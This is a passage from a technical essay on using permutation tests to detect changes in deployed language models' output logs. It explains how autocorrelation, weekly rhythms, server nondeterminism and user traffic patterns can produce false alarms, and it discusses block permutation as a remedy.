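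With $B$ shuffles, the p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so a single 5% test needs at least 19 shuffles. A team that monitors 1,000 series and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of 0.00005 or lower, which takes at least 19,999 shuffles per series.

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any $B$, but a small $B$ makes the verdict depend on which shuffles the computer draws. If full enumeration would give a p-value of 0.05, the result from 100 shuffles typically misses it by about 2 percentage points, and from 10,000 by about 0.2. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but a different seed could give a different verdict. Adding shuffles until the verdict is clear is a better use of computing time. *ecp* (2013) describes a package for the statistical language R with a stopping rule that limits the chance of reaching a different verdict than unlimited shuffling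 would.

The amount of computation depends mostly on the score. A CUSUM scan of 10,000 answers needs one pass through the log per shuffle, so 999 shuffles take about ten million steps, which is little work for a laptop. An energy scan uses the distances between all 50 million pairs of answers. It can store these distances but has to add them up again for every shuffle, so 999 shuffles take about 50 billion steps.

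### Scores learned from the data

A score can also come from a model trained on the log, such as a classifier that separates earlier answers from later ones, but the model may overfit. With 120 answers and embeddings of 200 coordinates, a simple linear rule can nearly always separate the first 60 answers from the last 60 perfectly, whether or not anything changed. The analyst can detect this overfitting with shuffled copies only by retraining the classifier on each copy, because it will then separate those perfectly too. With a large classifier and a thousand shuffles, retraining may take too much computation.

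Cui and colleagues' method, ART, avoids retraining by fitting one model to all the answers without using their order. It then gives each answer a score, which might be its distance from a typical answer or the number assigned to its cluster of similar answers. Reordering the log reorders the scores but doesn't change any of them. If the answers are independent and come from one distribution, the scores are therefore exchangeable, even though each one depends on the whole log.

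ART then replaces the scores with their ranks, breaking ties at random, and scans the ranks. If the scores are the raw values, one version of the scan is Pettitt's test. The ranks of $n$ scores are always the numbers from 1 to $n$, so the permutation null is the same for every log of that length, and one set of shuffles can be reused for thousands of them. Cui and colleagues recommend 200 shuffles by default.

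Even a valid scan for a shift in ranks can, like Pettitt's test, miss a change that leaves the average rank the same, so Cui and colleagues also offer a statistic that compares the whole distribution of ranks.

### E-Divisive in software testing

Matteson and James's E-Divisive procedure, which uses energy distance to look for several changes, judges the strongest split in each round with a permutation test. The test shuffles observations only within segments, because shuffling across segments would mix observations from before and after changes already accepted. It then repeats the search on every shuffled copy. The procedure stops at the first split that fails the test.

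Because the procedure stops there, it can report a change in a steady series only if the first test raises a false alarm. The chance of that is at most 5% if the observations are exchangeable. Later rounds have no such guarantee because they treat their segments as fixed, even though earlier rounds chose them from the same data. Song warns that valid calibration of one scan does not carry over to repeated segmentation.

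Matteson and James use 499 shuffles and give the p-value without the added 1, so it can be zero. This doesn't change their decisions at the 5% level, because they require a p-value strictly below 0.05, which allows at most 24 extreme shuffles, the same limit as under the standard formula.

The best-documented use of E-Divisive is in testing software speed. The database company MongoDB runs thousands of benchmarks as its code changes, and it used to flag any result that moved by more than about 10%. That system opened 2,393 tickets in five months, and only 24 issues proved useful, according to *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020). After the switch to E-Divisive, three months of results contained 12,321 change points at 178 versions of the code, and 126 of those versions matched a ticket that engineers considered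 worth tracking. Part of the improvement comes from grouping, since engineers reviewed one version of the code at a time. The new system needed at least three results after a change to raise an alert, and alerts typically came five or six days after the code was committed.

Another database company, DataStax, built a tool called Hunter on MongoDB's code but removed the permutation test. Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hunter* that the test was slow and its results varied between runs. They ran the original procedure 100 times on one of MongoDB's benchmark series. It found four change points in 43 runs, three in 50 runs and none in seven. On one of DataStax's own series, only 15 of 30 runs found both a slowdown and the fix that soon followed. This variation had caused MongoDB few problems because its system stored every change point that any run found.

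Much of the variation comes from the small number of shuffles. Ingo (2025), in *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava*, a history of the tool that grew out of Hunter, reports that every practical implementation he had seen used only 100. He considers 1,000 the minimum for a robust result and 10,000 better, but in those implementations, such counts would have increased the computation time from seconds to minutes or hours. Recursion makes the problem worse, because if one borderline split fails the test, the procedure stops and misses the splits it would have found next.

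Hunter instead uses Student's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups relative to the variation within them. The t-test gives the same answer every time and runs faster, although how much faster is unclear. Fleming and colleagues describe a tenfold reduction in running time, but their benchmark table shows a drop from 2.2 to 1.9 seconds.

The t-test brings back the problem at the start of this section, because Hunter applies it to a split that the search has already chosen, as if someone had named that split in advance. Fleming and colleagues describe no correction for the search. In the eight-day record, a t-test at the split after day 3 gives a p-value of 0.024, compared with 0.229 for the full permutation test. Some of this gap arises because the t-test assumes normally distributed data, which refusal flags are not. Hunter can discard changes smaller than about 5%, and engineers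 review the rest, so a false alarm takes some of their time. Someone who uses the p-value itself as evidence that a provider changed a model lacks these safeguards.

The largest comparison of these tools also uses engineers' judgment as the standard. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) had experts mark suspected changes in 1,154 series from MongoDB, Oracle and SAP, then ran twelve detectors on them. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its reports that match an expert's mark with the share of marked changes it finds. MongoDB's version of E-Divisive scored 0.86 out of 1 with default settings. Binary segmentation with a likelihood-based score and no shuffling did best overall. However, agreement with experts differs from the false-alarm rate, because nobody knows which of the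 marked changes were real.

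## What shuffling assumes, and how autocorrelation breaks it

A permutation test is guaranteed to control its false-alarm rate only if the logged values are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely when nothing has changed. An unchanged deployed model can still produce a log that is not exchangeable, and the test may then report a change that never happened.

### Exchangeable, independent, stationary, unchanged

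*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives the exact definition. The observations $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ are exchangeable if, for every permutation $\pi$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$,

$$(X_1, \ldots, X_n) \stackrel{d}{=} (X_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, X_{\pi(n)})$$

where $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same joint distribution. A permutation can move any entry to the front, so all entries must have the same distribution. It can also move any two entries to the front, so all pairs must be equally correlated. The first answer in a log has to resemble the thousandth as closely as it resembles the second.

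Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, and so do some dependent series. Suppose a provider picks one of several system prompts at random each month and uses it all month. Each answer's score is then $L + e_i$, where the level $L$ depends on the prompt and the $e_i$ are independent noise. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) gives this construction as an example of a series that is exchangeable but not independent. If $L$ and the noise have the same variance, any two scores from one month have a correlation of 0.5, however far apart they are. Shuffling the month's log doesn't change these correlations, so the test remains valid.

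The developer cannot see this correlation in one month's log, because $L$ is the same number throughout. According to *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), nobody can tell from a single series whether its entries are independent or only exchangeable. This follows from de Finetti's theorem, which says that an infinite exchangeable series behaves as if somebody had picked a distribution at random and then drawn every entry from it independently. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) treats the two assumptions as the same for infinite series.

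Correlation causes trouble when it depends on how far apart two entries are. The standard example is the first-order autoregressive series, in which each value keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the previous one and adds fresh noise:

$$X_t = \phi X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad -1 < \phi < 1$$

Here $X_t$ is the deviation from a fixed average. Once the series has settled down it is stationary, meaning that a stretch of any given length has the same joint distribution whenever it begins. Entries $k$ steps apart have correlation $\phi^k$. At $\phi = 0.5$ that is 0.5 for neighbors, 0.25 for entries two steps apart and about 0.001 for entries ten steps apart. Swapping the second and third entries lowers the correlation between the first two places from 0.5 to 0.25. This changes the joint distribution, so the series is not exchangeable even though it is stationary.

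A weekly pattern violates exchangeability even if every answer is independent of the others. If a model refuses 10% of requests on weekdays and 4% at weekends, because people ask different things at weekends, then a Tuesday answer and a Sunday answer have different distributions. Song lists such a pattern among the ways a series without a change point can fail to be exchangeable.

The effect of the weekly rhythm on the test depends on the length of the log. With 1,000 answers a day, a log that runs from Monday to Sunday contains a six-point drop after Friday. That drop is about eight times the typical difference at the same split in shuffled copies, so the scan will report a change. In a year of daily refusal rates, the test will instead miss a real change unless it is very large. Every week in the original series has two weekend days, so the rhythm cancels out when whole weeks are compared.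 Shuffling spreads the weekend days unevenly, which makes the variance of the difference between the two parts about eleven times as large as in the original.

### From an unchanged model to a fair comparison

The case for shuffling a log has three steps:

1. The model did not change.
2. Therefore the order of the log carries no information.
3. Therefore shuffled copies are fair comparisons.

If the outputs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the strongest split in the original sequence provably ranks in the top 5% among those of the shuffled sequences no more than 5% of the time. But the order can carry information even when the model has not changed.

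A model with fixed weights assigns the same output probabilities to the same prompt every time, but the log also depends on which prompts arrive and when. A user who asks twelve questions about a contract can produce twelve long answers in a row, and one who rephrases a refused request can get a second refusal. Earlier answers also become part of later prompts in the same conversation, so one early mistake can lower several grades. The order would carry no information only if the mix of requests stayed constant and each scored answer were unrelated to the ones before it.

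A small p-value is evidence against exchangeability, which may fail because the model changed, the traffic changed, or neighboring outputs resemble each other.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tests detectors that monitor a classifier's errors, with thresholds set on shuffled streams to give a 5% false-alarm rate. On two streams in their original order, the detectors raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs that contained none of the faults under study. Autocorrelation explained only part of the excess, and most of it came from real drift in each class's inputs. Setting the thresholds on streams in their original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to detect the fault.

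### Logging every answer twice

To isolate the effect of similarity between neighboring entries, suppose a faulty logger writes each entry in the eight-day record of refusals (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) twice. The file now has 16 entries but no more evidence about the refusal rate. The first six entries contain no refusals, whereas a steady rate would have produced three, so the maximum score is 3, twice the original 1.5.

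In the path drawing used for the original record, a score of 3 means reaching height 6 or −6. By the reflection principle, the 16-step paths that reach 6 and end at 0 match one to one with the paths that end at 12. Those have 14 steps up and two down, so there are $\binom{16}{2} = 120$ of them. Another 120 reach −6, and no path is long enough to do both. The eight refusals can fall among the 16 entries in 12,870 ways, so

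$$p = \frac{240}{12{,}870} \approx 0.019$$

The p-value for the original record was 0.229. Writing every entry three times would lower it to 0.0015, so the developer could make the result as significant as she liked by adding more copies of each entry.

In the duplicated log, each entry sits next to its duplicate, which makes long runs of refusals or answers common. Shuffling separates the pairs, so the shuffled logs have shorter runs and weaker splits, and the p-value comes out too low. Shuffling each pair as a unit, the idea behind block permutation, would bring the p-value back to 0.229.

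### How much the variance grows

Answers usually resemble their neighbors less closely than that, and the autoregressive series shows what partial resemblance does. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its terms. Among $m$ consecutive entries there are $m-k$ pairs at distance $k$, and each pair counts twice. If each entry has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance

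$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X_m) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right)\phi^k\right]$$

For independent entries the bracket equals 1. For a long autoregressive series the term $k/m$ becomes negligible wherever $\phi^k$ is not, and the geometric series adds up to $\phi/(1-\phi)$. The bracket then approaches

$$1 + \frac{2\phi}{1-\phi} = \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}$$

At $\phi = 0.5$, this *variance inflation* quickly approaches 3 as the number of entries in the average grows. It is 2.2 for five entries and 2.93 for 60.

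A shuffled copy contains the same values as the original series, so its entries are just as variable. But their order is random, so the average of either part varies about as much as it would if the entries were independent. The difference between the two averages therefore has three times the variance in the original series that it has in the shuffled copies, and $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$ times the standard deviation.

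With the split chosen in advance, a 5% test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 times its standard deviation across the shuffled copies. The real standard deviation is 1.73 times as large, so the threshold is only $1.96/1.73 = 1.13$ real standard deviations, which a normally distributed difference exceeds 26% of the time. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) likewise identifies the changed variance of the CUSUM as the main effect of autocorrelated noise.

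| Coefficient $\phi$ | Variance inflation | False-alarm rate of a 5% test at one fixed split |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.07% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65% |

A longer log does not lower the false-alarm rate. Doubling the log's length halves the variance of the averages in both the original and the shuffled copies, so the ratio of the two variances stays at 3 and the false-alarm rate stays at 26%.

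Logging more often raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose hourly scores have $\phi = 0.5$, and the developer starts recording the same slowly varying quantity every half hour. The correlation between neighboring scores rises to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, and the false-alarm rate rises to 42%. If the developer records a score every 15 minutes, the false-alarm rate reaches 56%.

The *effective sample size* is the number of entries divided by the variance inflation. It is the number of independent entries that would determine the average equally well. A month of hourly scores has 720 entries and an effective sample size of 240. Half-hourly scores double the entries to 1,440 but raise the effective sample size only to 247, so the extra entries add very little information. *DOMIC* (Kang and Seo, 2026) gives an effective sample size of 150 for a series of 600 entries with $\phi = 0.6$.

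Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect. If high values tend to follow low ones, perhaps because a router alternates between two slightly different servers, neighboring deviations cancel and the averages vary less than in shuffled copies. At $\phi = -0.5$, a fixed-split test almost never raises a false alarm, but it detects a real shift only if the difference between the two averages exceeds 3.4 of its own standard deviations, instead of 1.96. If a record alternates strictly between answers and refusals (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), the maximum score is 0.5, the lowest possible, so the p-value is 1.

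### What happens to a scan

Searching over splits makes the error larger. Song generated 1,000 autoregressive series of 120 values with $\phi = 0.5$ and no change, then ran a CUSUM scan on each with 199 shuffles. The test falsely reported a change in 488, a false-alarm rate of 48.8% (95% interval 45.7% to 51.9%) instead of the intended 5%.

The shuffles account for the search over splits, but they treat the entries as independent. A scan needs a higher threshold than a single split, and at a higher threshold the same inflation raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor. At 2.8 standard deviations, a plausible threshold for a scan of this kind, an independent series exceeds the threshold at any one split 0.5% of the time, and a series with $\phi = 0.5$ does so 10.6% of the time. That is a twentyfold increase, compared with a fivefold one at a threshold of 1.96, and the scan has 73 overlapping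 splits where the series could exceed the threshold.

Such a test still detects real changes, so it can look trustworthy. When Song added a shift of 0.85 standard deviations halfway through, the test that shuffled single entries had 94.8% power. But an alarm was only about twice as likely with the shift as without it. With the same power and an actual false-alarm rate of 5%, it would have been about 19 times as likely.

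Weak autocorrelation can also cause too many false alarms when each observation has many coordinates. In *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency*, Chen (2019) simulated 10,000 series of 200 ten-dimensional points, with no change and an autocorrelation coefficient of only 0.1. The scan that counts edges between similar points detected changes more often than it should have.

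This happens because autocorrelation affects which points the graph connects. At a coefficient of 0.1, the squared distance between consecutive points is on average 10% smaller than between distant ones. Consecutive points are therefore more likely to share an edge, and such an edge crosses only one split. When the graph has many of these edges, most splits have few edges crossing them, which counts as evidence of a change in the scan.

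More coordinates make this bias easier to detect. If the coordinates are independent, squared distances vary around their average by about 45% in ten dimensions, which largely hides a 10% difference, but by only about 6% in 500 dimensions. Autocorrelation may therefore affect a scan of embeddings even when it would hardly affect a scan of answer lengths.

Scores that test for more unusual changes are also vulnerable. Kang and Seo's detector tests for a change in how two variables depend on each other. When they calibrated it by shuffling individual time points, it falsely detected a change in 24.5% of unchanged series whose variables were autocorrelated.

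### Why the error survives in long series

Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, prove that without exchangeability a permutation test can fail to hold its false-alarm rate, however long the series. Their results concern stationary series with weak dependence, in which entries far enough apart are nearly independent. They show that such a series is exchangeable only if all its entries are independent. This result does not apply to the example of the monthly system prompt, because its entries stay equally correlated at any distance.

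The test they study asks whether neighboring entries are correlated, and its score is the sample correlation between them multiplied by $\sqrt n$. As the series grows, the scores of shuffled copies approach a normal distribution with variance 1, whatever the dependence in the original. If the true correlation is zero, the original's score also approaches a normal distribution, but with a variance $\gamma^2$ that depends on the series. The false-alarm rate of a two-sided test at level $\alpha$ therefore tends to

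$$2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\gamma}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% test. The rates in the table above come from the same formula, with the variance inflation in place of $\gamma^2$.

Because $\gamma$ has no upper limit, the false-alarm rate can come arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, suppose each entry is the product of two consecutive numbers in a series of independent, cubed normal draws. Neighboring entries share a factor but have zero correlation, so the null hypothesis is true, yet the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 77%.

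More data can increase the error, because the false-alarm rate approaches the wrong limit as the series grows. In one simulation by Romano and Tirlea, each entry was the product of four consecutive normal draws, and the false-alarm rate of a one-sided 5% test rose from 14.1% with ten entries to 33.6% with 1,000.

Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, examine a test closer to the change-point scan, the Mann–Kendall test. It compares every pair of entries in a series and counts how often the later one is larger. Pettitt's test makes the same comparison, but only between entries on opposite sides of a split. In simulated autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.6 and no trend, the one-sided 5% Mann–Kendall test found an upward trend 18.3% of the time with ten entries and 20.6% with 1,000. With a coefficient of −0.6, it found one at most 0.4% of the time.

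The score also affects whether dependence damages a test. Products of consecutive normal draws had made the test for correlation between neighbors badly unreliable, but when Romano and Tirlea ran the trend test on the same kind of series, its false-alarm rates stayed between 3.6% and 8.3%. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) reports a similar contrast for trends fitted by least squares, where ordinary shuffling controlled the error rate in one simulated setting but not in another.

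A model's grades could show the same pattern if they alternate between calm and erratic spells around a constant average. Neighboring grades may then be uncorrelated even though the sizes of their deviations are correlated. A CUSUM scan for a change in the average would be largely unaffected, but an energy scan, which also responds to changes in spread, could raise false alarms. Romano and Tirlea's remedy is to divide the score by an estimate of its standard deviation that allows for dependence.

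### Persistence that looks like change

Shuffling can help detect autocorrelation. Kang and Seo compute measures of autocorrelation on the original series and on shuffled copies, then compare them. This is a valid test of exchangeability, since the permutation guarantee holds for any score. A significant result is a reason not to shuffle single entries, but a non-significant one does not show that shuffling is safe, because the series may depend on its past in a way that the chosen measures miss.

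A significant result is also ambiguous because a real shift makes neighboring entries resemble each other. The record 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a sample correlation of about 0.63 between neighboring entries, even if the answers within each half are independent. A developer who allows for autocorrelation of that size may dismiss the shift that caused it.

Researchers also disagree about what "no change" should mean for dependent data. Romano and Tirlea's trend test uses stationarity as its null hypothesis. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, argue that stationarity is not a suitable definition, because dependence over time strongly influences which data an observer sees.

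In one of Romano and Tirlea's examples, a number rises by one at each step, except for a one in 10,000 chance that it falls back to its lowest value. The series is stationary if it starts from its long-run distribution. Yet a log of 1,000 consecutive entries rises without a break about 90% of the time, and no test could distinguish that rise from a lasting trend using the log alone.

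## How much dependence real series of model outputs contain

The error that shuffling introduces depends on how strongly a model's answers resemble those given shortly before and after. Researchers can measure this resemblance by sending one model the same question repeatedly for months, so that users don't affect the measurement.

### One physics question, every three hours

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, repeatedly asked a pinned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question at a temperature of 1. The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and had four options about two batteries and two light bulbs. The model earned a quarter of a point for each option it correctly chose or rejected. They asked the question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, and averaged the ten scores.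 Because of an interruption, nine of the 702 time points were missing, which left 6,930 answers with an average score of 0.632.

The scores showed no significant linear trend (t = −1.01, using standard errors that allow for autocorrelation). Tschisgale and Wulff then looked for repeating cycles with a Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies and measures how much the series varies at each frequency, called the power. Six frequencies stood out, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They calculated that these six account for 20.3% of the variance of the averaged scores.

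None of the six peaks has a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the model has a daily rhythm whose strength changes over the week. Multiplying a wave of one cycle per day by a wave of one cycle per week produces waves of $1 + \frac17$ and $1 - \frac17$ cycles per day, which have periods of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. One peak matches a predicted period exactly, and the 30.9-hour peak is somewhat off.

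### How many peaks chance would produce

To test which peaks were significant, Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the averages 1,000 times and computed the power at every frequency in each shuffled copy. Shuffling suits this test because they wanted to know whether the order mattered at all. But they set a separate threshold for each frequency, at the level that 5% of the shuffled copies exceeded, which makes it more likely that at least one peak will pass by chance. Judging a scan's strongest split by a threshold meant for one split chosen in advance is the same mistake.

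They analyzed the series in segments of 175 averages, which gives 88 frequencies. If the order carried no information, about 4.4 frequencies would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Six or more would pass in about 28% of such series if the frequencies were independent. This calculation and the ones below are not in the paper but use only its published settings and summary figures.

The 20.3% has a related problem, because Tschisgale and Wulff added up the power of frequencies they had selected for their high power. The weakest of the six accounts for 3.0% of the variance. If 4.4 frequencies passed by chance at about that level, the same formula would attribute 13% of the variance to rhythms that don't exist.

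The spread of the scores gives another estimate. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If the ten answers at each time point were independent and the model never varied over time, their averages would have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.260}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.0822$$

The actual standard deviation of the averages was 0.0829, so real variation over time makes up only about 2% of their variance, although sampling error would allow up to about 13%. A share of 20.3% would require a standard deviation of about 0.091. If the 2% is a daily or weekly rhythm, it cancels out over whole weeks, and shuffling this series would do little harm to a change-point test.

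A threshold based on the maximum in each shuffled copy would account for the search over frequencies, as it does for a scan over splits. The data and code are public, so anyone can run this test. A peak that passed would be good evidence of at least one rhythm. The strongest peak, at 21.0 hours, probably would not pass, because by a rough calculation, pure noise with the same variance would contain a peak at least that high about 40% of the time.

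The best evidence for a rhythm comes from testing only the four main frequencies that Tschisgale and Wulff's theory predicts: one cycle per week, one per day, and the two with periods of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. Peaks at two of these exceeded the threshold (the 7.3-day peak is as close to a week as the analysis can resolve), and two or more of the four would do so by chance only about 1.4% of the time. This argument works only if the list was fixed beforehand, and the theory is flexible. Any predicted peak can be missing under the theory, and there can be extra peaks related to multiples of the daily frequency.

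One of those extra explanations also contains an arithmetic error. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the 9.6-hour peak to waves of $2 \pm \frac17$ cycles per day and give their periods as 10.6 and 9.2 hours. The correct periods are 12.9 and 11.2 hours, which are too far from 9.6 hours to explain the peak. A weak weekly rhythm is still possible, but the data do not support the claim that rhythms cause a fifth of the variation.

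### Other measurements over time

Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same pinned version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change. However, their method could easily have missed a periodic pattern. It compared log probabilities from one 24-hour window with those from the next, so a daily pattern would largely cancel out, and its threshold was too high to detect small shifts.

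A larger data set covers newer models. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used 50,173 timestamped answers to test whether the time of a request helps predict if the answer is right, once the question is known. Adding the hour of the day increased the explained share of variance by less than 0.11 percentage points for every model, and adding the day of the week increased it by less than 0.04.

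These percentages are for single answers, whereas Tschisgale and Wulff's 20.3% is for averages of ten. Converted to single answers, their figure is about 2%, still roughly 20 times the upper limit that Wang and colleagues found. The comparison is imperfect because the total variance in the larger study includes differences between easy and hard questions, which makes any effect of time look smaller.

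An effect this small can still matter in a log with many answers per hour. Suppose the hour of the day accounts for 0.1% of the variance of single answers. Averaging 1,000 answers from the same hour cuts the random variation to 0.1% of that variance but leaves the hourly effect intact, so the two become equally large. Hourly averages from a popular service could then be clearly autocorrelated, even though a probe that collects ten answers at a time would show almost nothing.

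### From server load to different text

Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that heavy traffic makes the answers worse. To keep response times short, a provider could shorten prompts, send some requests to a quantized copy of the model, or restrict the model to a smaller vocabulary. They have no evidence that OpenAI did any of this, and they note that the pinned version may run on its own servers. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a five-day test of GPT-4.1 in which responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because of lower load, while average performance stayed relatively stable.

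Load can also change answers without any decision by the provider, because it changes the batch size and therefore the rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register next to $10^{20}$ and disappears.

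A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. When a server handles many requests in one batch, it can keep all its processor cores busy by giving each core whole sums. With few requests, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then add their partial results, which changes the order of the additions.

Thinking Machines Lab tested how far such differences spread by asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 and "New York City" in eight. When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

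Later work confirms the effect and adds other causes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about the serving engine SGLang, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the differences. According to *Vosti* (2026), results can also depend on how the server divides a long prompt and whether it reuses stored computations. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the 16-bit number format in which a model computes. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts then got a different answer, even though the model always chose its top-scoring token. They did not vary the load, but their experiment shows how easily small numerical differences change the text.

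The remedy slows the model down. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's tests, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the consistent routines. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why operators largely limit such routines to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the standard versions of SGLang and vLLM, another popular engine, can still produce answers that depend on the batch.

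Rounding is a poor explanation for a regular cycle in average scores, though. It has no obvious tendency to make answers worse, and in Rane's experiment some grades rose while others fell. At the temperature of 1 that Tschisgale and Wulff used, random sampling also adds far more variation than rounding does. Load-dependent rounding is more likely to leave a pattern in log probabilities or in the exact wording at temperature zero. None of these studies measured batch sizes and answers together over the day on a commercial API, so a link between time of day and the model's outputs through rounding is plausible but unmeasured.

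The amount of variation also differs between providers of the same model. Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies that served Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint reported a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, never did. Their explanation is that software, hardware and load can make an endpoint vary continually, which makes a change hard to distinguish from ordinary instability. A developer who measures little autocorrelation at one provider therefore can't assume the same of another.

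### Dependence from the users

A production log also reflects the habits of its users. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent between April 2025 and April 2026 to a platform hosting thousands of models. The public records include times, anonymous user numbers and token counts, which show how requests cluster. Without the text, readers can't measure how similar the refusals or grades within a cluster are.

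Both the clustering and the similarity affect the variance. If answers come in separate groups of $m$, and any two answers in a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance inflation of a long log's average is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Conversations are the most familiar kind of group. In 12 hours of requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, *ServeGen* (2025) found that 188,986 of 1,964,415 requests belonged to multi-turn conversations. There were 57,205 of these conversations, with about 3.3 requests each. If answers within a conversation had a correlation of 0.5 and all the conversations were equally long, the variance of the log's average would be only about 11% higher than with independent answers, because 90% of the requests were not part of such a conversation.

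A single heavy user can have a much larger effect. Nixon and colleagues found that most models, including many popular ones, get the majority of their traffic from relatively few users. If each customer's software sends 1,000 requests in a row, and any two answers in the run have a correlation of 0.05, the variance inflation is about 51. The run length is invented, but the example shows why a weak correlation across a long job can matter more than a strong one within a short chat.

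Much of the repeated traffic comes too fast for a person to have typed it. When a user sent another request to the same model, it arrived within 0.1 second of the previous one about half the time, and within ten seconds about 80% of the time. Some may be retries, which a program sends when an earlier attempt fails. Others may come from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and use each result in the next step, or from jobs that send many prompts at once. The records do not distinguish between these sources or show how often one refusal or mistake leads to another.

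The gaps between requests also depend on what people use a model for. They were shortest for MiniMax-M2.5, which people mostly use for coding and agents, and longest for DeepSeek-R1, whose long answers take time to read. An hour of logs may therefore contain long automated runs for one model and mostly separate questions for another.

Traffic varies with the time of day on some platforms. Nixon and colleagues found that it was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time throughout the year. But *FineServe* (2026), which covers 1.48 billion requests to 57 models over four months, found no pronounced daily pattern in the number of requests and attributes this to the platform's worldwide users. The mix of requests could still change during the day, for example if European students are most active at one hour and American programmers at another, but request counts alone cannot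 show whether it does.

For most models in the year-long trace, requests came in bursts, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. News events could cause such bursts and bring many similar questions at once, but the trace does not link any burst to the news. In the middle of one month, many users of a popular model became active at about the same time. Nixon and colleagues suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications might be responsible.

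Routing can also make a user's answers depend on one another. At quiet times, the platform kept most of a user's requests on one server, where it could reuse earlier computations, and at busy times it spread them across many servers. A faulty server could therefore damage a long run of that user's answers during a quiet hour but only scattered ones during a busy hour.

Over the year, the median answer length on the platform fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the typical prompt length stayed broadly stable. During the same period, users moved to newer models and spread their requests across more of them. A scan of answer lengths in such a log could find a strong split even if no individual model had changed.

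## Shuffling blocks, sessions or matched hours instead of single outputs

A permutation test is valid if the units it shuffles are exchangeable. An analyst can shuffle runs of consecutive answers, whole conversations or whole weeks instead of single answers, keeping the order inside each unit. The proof of the false-alarm rate then applies to those units. Larger units make exchangeability more plausible, but a log contains fewer of them, so the test has less power.

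### Blocks of consecutive answers

*Block permutation* cuts a series of $n$ entries into $L$ blocks of $K$ consecutive entries, so $n = KL$. Each shuffled copy has the blocks in random order, but the entries within each block stay in their original order. The analyst scans every copy at all allowed splits, including those inside blocks, and computes the p-value as before.

Kirch and Steinebach (2006) studied series close enough to independence for ordinary shuffling to work, in *Permutation principles for the change analysis of stochastic processes under strong invariance*. Kirch (2007) shuffled blocks to handle stronger dependence, in *Block Permutation Principles for the Change Analysis of Dependent Data*, which built on Kirch's 2006 Cologne doctoral thesis, *Resampling Methods for the Change Analysis of Dependent Data*.

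Song also tried four block lengths on the series of 120 entries with $\phi = 0.5$, where shuffling single entries had a false-alarm rate of 48.8%. Song measured power with the same shift of 0.85 standard deviations in the middle of the series.

| Block length | Blocks | Possible orders | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
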